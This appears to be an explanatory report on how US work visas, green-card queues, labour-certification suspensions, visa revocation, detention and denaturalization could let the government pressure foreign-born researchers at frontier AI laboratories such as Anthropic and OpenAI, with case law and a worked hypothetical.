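# Immigration status, security clearances and compulsory service as state leverage over AI researchers

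## Who does frontier AI research, and what a state can take from them

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, in China, DeepSeek. Their researchers and engineers come from all over the world, and to keep working they need permissions that only governments can grant, though employers can help with the paperwork. They need the right to live and work in the country where the laboratory is, and some need permission to handle secret or export-controlled material. Those subject to conscription need to be excused from service, and those who travel abroad need one state to let them leave and another to let them in.

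A government that wants something from an AI company can therefore put pressure on the people who work there. Leverage is the ability to change what a person does by threatening to withdraw something that person needs, or by promising to grant it. Offering a quick decision on permanent residence to someone who has waited years for it may persuade them as well as any threat. Leverage depends on the person really needing what the government controls, so the US government has very little over a Canadian researcher who would be just as happy working in Toronto.

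A recent US fee on work visas illustrates how pressure on a firm differs from pressure on its employees. In September 2025, the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee on certain petitions for the H-1B, a temporary US work visa for skilled specialists (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft cut their applications, while the frontier laboratories filed more. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H-1B visas* puts Anthropic's certified applications at 59 in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI's at 63, up from 20. The rise does not prove that the fee deterred nobody, because the Labor Department certifies a position before the company files the visa petition, and both companies were growing fast. But a recruiter called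 the fee "a rounding error against the cost of not landing the right researcher", and even if all 59 of Anthropic's applications had attracted it, the total of $5.9 million would have been small relative to the company's revenue. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) puts that revenue at $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026.

If the government refuses a petition or ends a researcher's status, the laboratory can pay lawyers, keep the job open or offer a desk in a foreign office, but it cannot issue a residence permit. Anthropic was better placed when the US government acted against the company itself in 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce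 Department for a time restricted exports of two of its models. Anthropic could offset any lost revenue against the rest of its business, and it sued over the designation in its own name. An employee who loses the right to stay may lose their job and home at once, so an employee facing that threat may well give way on a point that the company would have fought over.

Four questions help to tell a strong lever from a weak one:

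- How many key staff does it reach? Key staff are the people whose absence would hold up a model, so total headcount is a poor guide.
- How fast does it act? Someone who stands to lose a permit next week has fewer ways out than someone with two years to find another permit or another country.
- Can it single out one person? An official who can only apply a rule to everybody has nothing to trade with an individual.
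- Can a court review it? A judge who can quickly suspend an order takes much of the force out of it, though a threat may do its work before anyone sues.

By these tests, the $100,000 fee gave the state little leverage. It applied to applicants living overseas, so it hardly affected people already on staff. A presidential proclamation imposed it quickly, but on a class of petitions rather than on named individuals. A federal judge in Massachusetts vacated it in June 2026, about nine months after its introduction, although another judge had earlier upheld it. The government appealed, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that court orders were still blocking collection in late October.

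### Where the researchers come from

Most discussions start from the finding that at least 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 brief by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET merged lists of the 100 US-based AI researchers with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index (a score that combines papers and citations). Of the 217 people on the merged list, at least 152 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

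Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on a legal and policy site, presents this as the situation in July 2023 and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories have recruited heavily from the same pool. But the brief rests on papers from 2010 to 2021 and on careers as of September 2022. About 74 percent of the 217 held university posts while they were publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022. "Foreign-educated" would also include someone born in Ohio with an Oxford doctorate. The 70 percent is good evidence that people from abroad did much of the leading American AI research of the 2010s, but it is not much use for estimating their share of the staff at OpenAI or Anthropic today.

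Conference papers give a more recent picture. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute that closed in 2025, traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine-learning conferences, and treated the country of each researcher's first degree as their country of origin. This is a rough proxy, since a student who left Shanghai at eighteen for a college in Michigan counts as American. When MacroPolo (2020) classed 53 percent of top-tier researchers as immigrants or foreign nationals, it meant only that they worked outside the country of their first degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis for the 2022 conference, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, extended the series to 2025.

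| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 47% | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | 57% | 34% | 41% |

The workplace figures for 2019 come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which puts the US share in 2022 at 42 percent rather than 46. Some of the change may also reflect the sample, which grew from 675 authors to more than 10,000 while the conference expanded, but the direction is hard to doubt. Among authors at US institutions, the group that matters for American immigration law, 31 percent in 2019 had a first degree from the United States, 27 percent from China, and 11 percent each from Europe and India. The Chinese and American groups together had grown from 58 to 75 percent by 2022, and the Chinese share rose another 4 points by 2025.

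Other figures attributed to MacroPolo conflict with these. Just Security cites MacroPolo as finding that 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work at US institutions. Both numbers appear in "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a website that carries the MacroPolo name. But MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish no new work on its site. The Version 3.0 page also gives the share of top China-educated researchers who are in China as only 11 percent, while the Carnegie Endowment study gives it as 69 percent. The Carnegie study keeps to MacroPolo's original method, and its figures are the ones to use.

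Most Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-origin authors in the 2019 sample who were then at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 41 of them in companies. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, so even a small outflow can matter a good deal. During those six years there were long visa delays and a run of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. That so many stayed anyway suggests that they value life in the United States highly, which would give force to a threat to end it. It may equally mean that many of them secured permanent status long ago and have little to fear. Sheehan and Zhuang do not report legal status, so we cannot tell from their count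 which explanation is right.

### Why "foreign-born" overstates the exposure

Two researchers born in Hyderabad may work side by side, but the US government can do very different things to them if one holds a temporary visa and the other is a US citizen.

| Legal position in the United States | What the government can do to the person's right to live and work there |
|---|---|
| Temporary visa holder | Refuse a renewal or a new visa, or end the person's status; in some categories the status depends on one employer |
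| Green-card holder (lawful permanent resident) | Start deportation proceedings; the card does not depend on one employer |
| Naturalized citizen | Ask a court to cancel the citizenship, on grounds such as fraud in obtaining it |
| Citizen by birth | Nothing; pressure has to come through other permissions, such as a security clearance |

The first three groups are all usually "foreign-born", but only the first routinely depends on official decisions. Export law draws a similar line, since its restrictions on "foreign persons" do not cover citizens or green-card holders.

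No frontier laboratory publishes how its researchers divide among these four groups. The nearest substitute is a count of visa approvals. Rahman, using data from US Citizenship and Immigration Services, reports that the agency approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic in fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, according to the company's share prospectus, as cited by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These figures don't establish what share of Anthropic's staff is exposed, although the first is about 4 percent of the second.

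Dividing the 219 H-1B approvals by Anthropic's 5,300 employees would not give the share of its researchers who are exposed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that the 219 are approvals over the whole period and need not match the present H-1B workforce. Some of those people will have left or obtained green cards. The count also omits everyone on another temporary permission, such as the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability or the work permission that follows a student visa. The 5,300 include every salesperson and lawyer in the company. If, purely for illustration, 1,000 of them do research and all 219 approvals went to current researchers, over a fifth of the research staff would be exposed, before counting anyone on an O-1. Outsiders cannot tell whether the actual share is small or substantial.

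The larger technology companies have more H-1B approvals, but the figures cover all kinds of jobs. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) counts 1,555 approvals for new H-1B employment at Meta in fiscal 2025, 1,394 at Microsoft and 1,050 at Google. In the applications that precede those approvals, computer and information research scientists made up 4 percent of Google's positions and about 17 percent of Meta's. Software developers made up most of the rest, and some of them surely work on frontier models, but the job title does not show which.

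Researchers' exposure to immigration pressure probably falls with age. International students account for 80 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities, according to the National Foundation for American Policy, and a company that hires one after graduation usually has to file an H-1B petition. CSET thinks most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated people on its list arrived before 2010, which has given them time to become permanent residents or citizens. IFP's *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025), from a group that campaigns for more high-skilled immigration, adds that researchers on H-1B or O-1 visas who travel abroad can face months of delay in renewing them. Immigration authorities may therefore have little leverage over the best-known names on a laboratory's papers, but they have considerable leverage over people two or three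 years out of a doctorate, who run many of the experiments.

### Targeted threats, general rules and side effects

In the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI regulation could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". It also warned that policies which "restrain the flow of professional and technical talent" could make it harder to recruit and keep people. Targeted action would be leverage in the full sense, because a government would be choosing people by their employer and could stop once the company gave way. A general restriction applies whatever a company says about AI, but it increases the number of people whose lives depend on an official's decision.

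A prospectus lists possible risks, and Hindustan Times stresses that the filing does not establish that the government has begun any visa action against Anthropic's employees. The warning is still plausible, because the government had acted against the company by other means over the previous year.

Some measures fall between a targeted threat and a general rule. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labour-certification programme through which some foreign workers obtain green cards. Such a suspension applies to a company rather than to named individuals, but much of the harm falls on foreign employees who were counting on a green card.

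It is harder to establish that the $100,000 H-1B fee was intended as leverage over AI researchers than that it has the form of leverage. The administration said it wanted to stop abuse of the H-1B programme and the undercutting of wages, and to protect national security. Companies and trade groups dispute that higher visa fees help American workers, but that is a disagreement about labour policy. H-1B employers range from Goldman Sachs to Walmart, so a fee on all of them would be a poorly targeted way to steer a handful of AI laboratories.

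Security rules can produce the same kind of side effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off access for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. On its face this was an export measure that affected staff only incidentally, but officials may have partly welcomed that effect. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models.

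The government's motive may make little immediate difference to a researcher who cannot open the model, but it affects what the researcher can do about it. If the lost access is a side effect, the researcher cannot restore it by complying, because nobody has asked for anything. The researcher still depends on the government, though, and an official who later wants something from a laboratory can use that dependence without passing a new rule.

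## How work visas and green cards make staff depend on the state

A foreign graduate who wants to stay in the United States and do AI research needs a series of permissions. Getting them all can easily take more than ten years for someone born in India. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides most applications through its agency US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the Labor Department checks wages and recruitment, and the State Department issues visas abroad. The employer files most of the paperwork, so the graduate depends on the company as well as the government.

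| Step | Who decides | How long it takes or lasts | If the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work permission after graduation | USCIS, on the university's recommendation | One year, plus two for science and engineering graduates | The graduate may spend 90 days in total out of work, or 150 with the extension |
| H-1B | USCIS, after a lottery for most first-time workers | Up to three years at a time, normally six in all | Up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave |
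| O-1 | USCIS | Up to three years, then renewable | Up to 60 days, as for the H-1B |
| Labour certification (PERM) | Labor Department | Well over a year in 2025 | A new employer starts again |
| Immigrant petition | USCIS | Weeks for an extra fee, otherwise months | The worker usually keeps the place in the queue |
| Queue for a green card | Congress sets the limits, and the State Department publishes the cut-off dates | From nothing to more than a decade, depending on category and country of birth | The worker still needs a temporary status |
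| Green-card application | USCIS, or a consulate abroad | Months or longer | After 180 days the worker can usually move to a similar job |

### From student status to the H-1B

Foreign students can usually work for a year after graduating under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and graduates in science and engineering can add two more years. Companies use that time to try to get them an H-1B. If USCIS refuses the OPT work permit, the graduate cannot start the job. If the three years run out before the H-1B comes through, the graduate has to find another status or leave the country.

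Student status has become less predictable. DHS has long admitted students for the duration of their studies, but in July 2026 it published a rule that would admit them for a fixed period instead. The university notice *DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status (D/S)* (WashU, 2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the rule on September 14, the day before it was due to take effect.

Companies compete for about 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, which USCIS allocates by lottery. For fiscal 2027, DHS weighted the lottery towards better-paid jobs (Financial Express, *Trump extends $100K H-1B fee for another year*, 2026). That probably helps the frontier laboratories, which pay far more than the outsourcing firms competing for the same visas. If a candidate is selected, the employer files a petition, and USCIS decides whether the job requires a specialized degree and whether the candidate has one.

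Researchers with a strong record can apply for an O-1 instead, which has no lottery, six-year limit or H-1B fees. But it still requires a sponsor, and a USCIS officer has considerable discretion in judging whether the applicant's work is extraordinary.

The government has tried to make employers pay $100,000 for a new H-1B, but courts have blocked the requirement. President Trump signed Proclamation 11069 on September 18, 2026, which extended the requirement to September 21, 2027. The Massachusetts ruling against the payment was already in force, because a federal appeals court had refused in July to suspend it, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. On September 30 a California judge also blocked the agencies from enforcing the payment, including under the extension, until they follow the normal procedure for making rules.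 National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) concludes that employers do not currently have to pay.

The government appealed the California order on October 9, and a hearing on its request to pause that case is set for January 14, 2027, according to National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026). Two other challenges are before appeals courts in Boston and Washington. USCIS has said it intends to collect the payment if the courts lift the orders, so a company that hires from abroad cannot be sure what it will owe.

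Some employers had to wait even after courts ruled in their favor. The law firm Meltzer Hellrung said that USCIS took longer to process petitions filed without the $100,000 payment than the 15 business days that employers pay extra to guarantee. The firm was organizing a possible lawsuit by several companies, but approvals began to arrive before anyone filed it, as Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026) reports. This is one firm's account and doesn't show that officials delayed on purpose, but it shows how applicants can keep waiting even when an agency obeys a court order.

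The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has proposed a separate fee of $103,265. Unlike the $100,000 payment, it would cover every petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for students who switch to an H-1B inside the United States. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) states that the fee is meant to recover part of the government's costs of running the immigration system. Public comments closed on September 24, and DHS had not issued a final rule by early October. Frontier laboratories could afford the fee, but a start-up hiring its first five researchers might well be unable to.

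The government defends the $100,000 payment mainly as a remedy for low wages and abuse of the programme. The White House says registrations by the largest IT outsourcing firms have fallen by 92 percent since the payment began, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). Research on wages is mixed. Maglione and Caldwell, in a Bloomberg report of November 2026, cite a recent study by a Harvard economist and former Trump adviser, which found that skilled immigration lowers the pay of college-educated Americans, especially in science. This is a serious argument about the labour market as a whole, but it applies less to the few hundred people who can train a frontier model, because laboratories pay them very highly.

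When Trump extended the payment, he also ordered cabinet officials to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of American workers when reviewing H-1B applications. This may matter more to an AI laboratory than the payment, because it gives officials a reason to treat two identical researchers differently depending on their employer.

### Travel and social-media review

A researcher who changes from student to H-1B status inside the United States does not need a new visa until she travels abroad. If her visa has expired, she then has to apply for a new one at a US consulate before she can return. The State Department now reviews the online presence of all H-1B applicants and their dependants and tells them to make their social-media profiles public. According to Rahman, the department says it does this to identify people whom the law bars from entry, including possible threats to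 national security or public safety.

A consular officer may therefore see a researcher's public posts about her employer's quarrel with the government. There is no evidence that officers have refused AI researchers visas over such posts, but some people have stopped travelling anyway. Yash Sharma, an Indian software engineer at Google who had spent six years on an H-1B, told Maglione and Caldwell that he had not left the country for a year and a half because he feared he might not get back in. No official had told him to stay, but he missed family visits and work conferences.

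### The labour certification and the green-card queue

Most employers who want to sponsor a green card start with a permanent labour certification, usually called PERM. The company advertises the job, offers at least the prevailing wage, and certifies to the Labor Department that it could not find a qualified American. If the department refuses, the company can ask for a review or start again, while the worker stays on her temporary visa. Distinguished researchers can skip this step by showing that they have extraordinary ability or that their work is in the national interest, and they can file these petitions without an employer. Many people at frontier laboratories probably try. Sharma applied on the basis of extraordinary ability, and USCIS turned him down after months.

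On October 8, 2026, the Labor Department suspended eight companies from PERM, including Microsoft, Adobe, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services. Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the department would not accept new applications from them or process pending ones. Existing visas remained valid. Vice President JD Vance accused Microsoft of laying off about 6,000 Americans in a year while employing 6,300 people on H-1Bs, and of making false statements in its applications. International Business Times' *Vance Suspends Microsoft's PERM Filings* notes that these are allegations and that no official announced a criminal charge.

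Vance also said that Microsoft had replaced each laid-off worker with one and a half foreign ones, which does not follow from his own numbers. dpa-AFX's *US Suspends Microsoft And Adobe From Labour Certification Programme* (2026) reports Microsoft's reply that 80 percent of its roughly 6,000 H-1B applications in the last fiscal year were to extend or change the status of people it already employed. That would leave about 1,200 new workers, close to the 1,394 new H-1B approvals that the National Foundation for American Policy counted for the company in fiscal 2025. Vance's comparison does not show that Microsoft misled the department about its search for American candidates, though the government may still be right that it did.

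The suspension comes close to leverage in the full sense. Shafaq News' *US suspends Microsoft, Adobe from key green-card program* reports that Vance said it would last until the administration saw changes in the companies' hiring practices, so the companies know what they have to do to end it. In May the Labor Department also suspended the software firm Cloudera for 180 days, with a possible extension. The Department of Labor (2026) said then that it could act against any employer under investigation for possible fraud or wilful misrepresentation in the programme, which means it would not have to prove anything before stopping green-card cases.

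OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the eight, but any of them could face an investigation. Under Project Firewall, an enforcement campaign that began in September 2025, the Labor Secretary can personally certify an investigation of an H-1B employer if there is reasonable cause to suspect a violation, without waiting for a complaint. The law firm Vorys lists the possible penalties as back pay, fines and exclusion from the H-1B programme.

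The PERM rules may also become stricter. In March the Labor Department proposed a new way of calculating the prevailing wage (Department of Labor 2026), and in November it proposed tighter requirements for companies that sponsor workers for permanent residence, as Maglione and Caldwell report. Neither proposal takes effect until the department issues a final rule.

Once the Labor Department certifies the job, the employer files an immigrant petition, and USCIS checks that the worker is qualified and the company can pay her. The worker then joins a queue, normally ordered by the date of the PERM application. Congress allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and generally limits people born in any one country to 7 percent of the total, regardless of the country's population. In December 2025, the State Department was making green cards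 in the main category for people with advanced degrees available to people born in India only if their place in the queue dated from before mid-May 2013. For people born in China, the cut-off was June 2021.

During this wait, a worker whose green-card case is far enough along can extend an H-1B beyond the usual six years. So an Indian engineer may depend on official decisions for most of her career, while a French colleague hired on the same day gets a green card in a few years. When the Indian engineer's turn comes, she files the green-card application itself, and after it has been pending for 180 days she can usually move to a similar job and keep the application. A refusal at that stage puts her back on her H-1B, if she still has one.

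### Losing or changing a job

An H-1B worker can generally start a new job as soon as USCIS receives the new employer's petition. A laboratory can therefore hire a competitor's researcher within days, although it normally has to begin a new PERM application if the researcher wants a green card.

If the job ends before the new petition arrives, the worker has a grace period of up to 60 days, or until her authorized stay runs out if that comes sooner. DHS introduced it in 2017 for H-1B, O-1 and several other categories. It does not allow her to work, and she can use it only once in each authorized period. DHS can also shorten or remove it in an individual case, as Shen (2026) points out in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

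In September 2026 DHS proposed to abolish the grace period. Workers would lose their status the day after their jobs ended, and *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that some would become immediately removable. DHS argues that Congress tied these visas to particular jobs, so people who no longer have those jobs should not keep their status. It also expects the change to reduce its workload, because it may have had to check the grace period in more than 1.9 million filings since fiscal 2018. Prothom Alo's *Trump administration proposes ending 60-day H-1B visa grace period after job loss* reports that DHS also says employers could offer the jobs to equally qualified Americans.

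Shen answers that DHS created the grace period under the same statutory power it now cites to end it. He also doubts the savings, since DHS does not say how many of the 1.9 million filings needed more than a first look. To stay in the country lawfully, a dismissed worker would have to apply for visitor status at once. The next employer's petition would have to wait for that decision, so USCIS would handle two cases instead of one. The Chamber's point about paperwork is hard to dismiss, although it represents companies that want to hire these workers. Comments closed on November 10, and the 60-day grace period remains available until DHS publishes a final rule.

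### A researcher whose employer falls out with the government

An imaginary researcher, born in Chennai, finished a doctorate in the United States in May 2018. She worked on OPT for a year and moved to H-1B status on October 1, 2019. Her employer, an AI laboratory, filed her PERM application in March 2022, and USCIS approved her immigrant petition in February 2023. Her six years on the H-1B ended on September 30, 2025, but she was still waiting for a green card, so USCIS extended her status to September 30, 2028. On January 4, 2027, the laboratory publicly refuses a government demand, though nobody accuses her of anything.

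If the Labor Department investigates the laboratory and freezes its PERM cases, the freeze will hardly affect a researcher whose job it certified years ago. A colleague hired in 2025 is more exposed, because he will have to leave the country when his six years of H-1B status run out unless somebody files a PERM application or an immigrant petition for him in time. He can avoid that by moving to a competitor that the department has not suspended, so the freeze puts pressure on the laboratory mainly by giving its foreign staff a reason to quit.

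Suppose instead that the laboratory loses government business and cuts her job on March 1, 2027. Her grace period runs to April 30. If USCIS receives a petition from a competitor on April 20, she can start working for the competitor that day. But USCIS normally considers the grace period when it decides the new petition, so she may only learn later that an officer thinks she should have had less time. If DHS had abolished the grace period by then, she would have been out of status since March 2.

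She might also fly to Chennai in July 2027 to see her parents. If the visa in her passport has expired, she needs a new one to return to work in the United States. A consular officer can hold her application for further checks, and she cannot return while it is pending. Her H-1B approval is still valid, but it does not allow her to board a flight back without a visa. Officials can also revoke a visa before it expires, which the next section covers.

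The riskiest date for her is September 30, 2028, when her status expires. The laboratory can apply for an extension six months earlier. If USCIS has not decided by the expiry date, she may keep working for up to 240 days, until May 28, 2029. If it refuses on October 2, 2028, she has to stop work that day, and the grace period will not help her because it cannot run beyond her authorized stay. USCIS can find that the laboratory has not documented the job properly, which would not be an accusation against her. It cannot lawfully refuse because it dislikes the laboratory's opinions.

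Finally, DHS can revoke the immigrant petition it approved in 2023. She could keep working until September 2028, but she would lose the basis for any further extension and, depending on the reason for the revocation, might lose her place in the queue too. A new employer could make her eligible for extensions again by filing a new PERM application, but it would have to file by about the end of September 2027, because the application must generally be a year old before it supports an extension.

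### What *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* means for a revoked petition

In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (December 2024), the Supreme Court made this kind of revocation very hard to challenge. Amina Bouarfa, a US citizen, had petitioned for her husband to become a permanent resident. USCIS approved the petition, then revoked its approval two years later because it concluded that he had once entered into a sham marriage to get around immigration law. Bouarfa sued, arguing that the evidence did not support this conclusion.

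The Court held unanimously that federal courts could not hear her claim. Under the immigration statute, the Secretary of Homeland Security may revoke an approved petition "at any time" for what he "deems to be good and sufficient cause". Congress has separately barred courts from reviewing decisions that the statute leaves to the Secretary's discretion. Bouarfa argued that the sham-marriage rule left USCIS no choice, since it forbids the agency to approve a petition for someone who has entered into such a marriage. The Court replied that the rule does not require the agency to revoke an approval it has already given, so the revocation was still discretionary.

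The same provision covers employers' immigrant petitions, so the ruling applies to the researcher from Chennai. USCIS must give notice and let the petitioner respond, but the notice normally goes to the employer, and a judge will not usually review whether the agency weighed the response fairly. The Court noted that Bouarfa could file a new petition and seek review if USCIS denied it. A laboratory could do the same, but it might first need a new labour certification, which it could not get while suspended by the Labor Department.

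The ruling concerned an ordinary complaint that the agency had misread the evidence. The Court did not decide whether a company could sue by alleging that officials had revoked its petitions to punish its speech. The ruling also does not cover H-1B petitions, which fall under a different part of the statute. The regulations list the grounds on which USCIS may revoke an H-1B approval, so a judge has a standard to apply.

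### How far visas tie people to their jobs

A researcher who needs a sponsor has a reason to tolerate treatment she would otherwise resist, because her employer can decline to start her PERM application or start it late. Maglione and Caldwell report that in November IBM told staff it would no longer sponsor visas for most consulting jobs, so those affected had to transfer abroad or plan to leave by the end of the year. Vance called H-1B workers at Microsoft "foreign indentured servants".

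In *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), the economists Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie used a large government survey of college graduates and found that temporary visa holders voluntarily changed jobs at about the same rate as similar American-born workers. But visa holders moved much more often once they received a green card, and from this jump Hunt and Xie estimate that the application period reduces voluntary moves by about 20 percent. Applicants seem to put off leaving to avoid disrupting their applications.

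In *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (2012), Sankar Mukhopadhyay and David Oxborrow matched comparable workers in a survey of new permanent residents and estimated that a green card raised the pay of employer-sponsored immigrants by about $11,860 a year. Their pay probably rose partly because they could now credibly threaten to leave their employer.

Both studies cover skilled workers in general, and a well-known AI researcher with three job offers probably has more freedom than the average person in either sample. The studies also measure whether people change jobs, not whether they would give in to an official. A researcher can escape a bad employer by moving to a competitor, but she deals with the same USCIS wherever she works in the United States. The 20 percent figure is therefore some evidence of the employer's power over her, but much weaker evidence of the government's.

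The findings also raise a problem for the government's argument about wages. If workers who cannot easily leave accept lower pay, ending the grace period would further weaken their bargaining power and make them cheaper to employ. Making it easier for them to change jobs would do more to protect American wages, at least against competition from underpaid visa holders.

### The four tests

| Official act | Which key staff it reaches | How fast it acts | Can it single out one person? | Can a court review it? |
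|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an H-1B or O-1 extension | Anyone on these visas when the extension falls due | At once, if the old status has expired | Yes | Yes, but the person usually has to stop work meanwhile |
| Suspending an employer from PERM | Staff without a labour certification | Over months or years | No, it applies to the employer | Probably, if the employer sues |
| Revoking an immigrant petition | Staff in the green-card queue | Usually over months or years | Yes | Hardly at all since *Bouarfa* |
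| Shortening the grace period | Staff who have just lost or left a job | Within 60 days | Yes | Uncertain, because the rule makes it discretionary |
| Refusing a new visa at a consulate | Staff who travel with an expired visa | At once | Yes | Very rarely |

To use the fastest measures, officials have to wait for an extension to fall due, a job to end or a researcher to travel. They can revoke an immigrant petition at any time, with little risk from the courts, but the researcher then often has months or years to find another route. PERM suspension is the easiest measure to use against a company in a dispute, but the company's foreign staff can escape it by leaving for a competitor.

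The state's leverage over foreign researchers varies most with their country of birth. Researchers usually become less vulnerable to it as they get older, but those born in India may still be on temporary visas in their forties, when some of them run the teams that train the models. A laboratory with several such people in senior roles has more to lose from a hostile immigration agency than its total number of visa holders would suggest.

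## Visa revocation, detention and deportation of individuals

The Secretary of State can revoke a visa at any time, whereas officials can refuse an H-1B extension only after someone applies for one. The Secretary can also make a green-card holder deportable by signing a letter. Since March 2025, the Trump administration has used these powers against students and scholars for what they wrote or said, and against people who study how social-media companies moderate their platforms.

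### From a signature to a deportation

Under 8 U.S.C. 1201(i), the Secretary of State or a consular officer may revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion". Neither has to hold a hearing or find that the holder did anything wrong. A visa is only permission to seek entry, so a researcher already in the country does not automatically lose her status when her visa is revoked. But a separate provision makes her deportable if the revoked visa was temporary.

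Congress barred courts from reviewing visa revocations, except as part of a deportation case in which the revocation is the only ground for deportation. This exception doesn't help a researcher whose visa the State Department revokes while she is at a conference in Vancouver. She cannot return to the United States, and because she is already abroad, there is no deportation case in which a judge could review the revocation.

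Green-card holders, who have no temporary visa to lose, can still be deported on foreign-policy grounds under 8 U.S.C. 1227(a)(4)(C). The provision applies to any noncitizen whose presence or activities the Secretary of State reasonably believes would have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". It protects beliefs, statements and associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless the Secretary personally determines that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake. In *Matter of Ruiz-Massieu* (1999), the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the Justice Department, held that a letter from the Secretary giving a plausible reason is enough to prove the charge.

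Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that carries out deportations, can detain people while their cases are pending. Many detainees can ask an immigration judge for release on bond. Justice Department regulations don't allow this for people charged on the foreign-policy ground, who can usually win release before their cases end only through a federal district court.

| Stage | Who decides | When an independent judge can intervene |
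|---|---|---|
| Visa revocation or foreign-policy finding | State Department | Almost never in an individual case, though courts have heard challenges to whole policies |
| Deportation charges | DHS | Hardly ever, because 8 U.S.C. 1252(g) bars most claims about the decision to start a case |
| Arrest and detention | ICE | In some parts of the country, a district judge can order release |
| Deportation hearing | Immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department | Not yet |
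| First appeal | Board of Immigration Appeals | Not yet, but the government normally cannot deport the person meanwhile |
| Petition for review | Federal appeals court | Here, if the person files within 30 days; the court must grant a separate order to delay deportation |
| Deportation | ICE | Only through an emergency order |

A researcher therefore cannot count on seeing an independent judge until near the end of the process. By then she may have spent months in detention or given up and left the country.

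Naturalized citizens are much safer than noncitizens. To cancel someone's citizenship, the government has to sue in a federal district court under 8 U.S.C. 1451 and prove that the person obtained it illegally, or by concealing or misrepresenting something important. The Supreme Court requires "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence, and criticizing the government is not a ground for revocation. But civil cases have no time limit, and the application form asks about every organization the applicant has ever belonged to, so a government lawyer can choose a person first and then search twenty-year-old paperwork for a mistake.

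The Justice Department filed about 11 denaturalization cases a year between 1990 and 2017. In June 2025 its Civil Division told its lawyers to prioritize such cases, including any outside the listed categories that it considered important enough. In December 2025 the New York Times reported that USCIS had asked its offices to refer 100 to 200 possible cases a month. A person who loses citizenship this way normally returns to holding a green card, and deporting them requires a separate case. The threat of denaturalization would worry a senior researcher who had left something off a form, but carrying it out would take years.

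### Whether a judge can free someone quickly

In March 2025 immigration agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, an Algerian citizen with a green card, at his university residence in Manhattan. Khalil had been prominent in protests at Columbia University against Israel's war in Gaza. Secretary of State Marco Rubio invoked the foreign-policy ground, and the government said the protests had created a hostile environment for Jewish students. Khalil spent more than 100 days in detention in Louisiana. Michael Farbiarz, a district judge in New Jersey, found that using the foreign-policy ground against him was probably unconstitutional and ordered his release in June.

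The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, voted two to one in January 2026 to overturn that order. According to NDTV's *Palestinian Activist Mahmoud Khalil Appeals To US Supreme Court*, the court held that Khalil could raise his claims only by appealing against a deportation order. He asked the Supreme Court in October to reverse the decision, and an earlier order protects him from arrest in the meantime. DHS says it acted within its authority and has urged him to leave voluntarily, according to Israel National News' *Anti-Israel activist Mahmoud Khalil appeals to Supreme Court to avoid deportation*.

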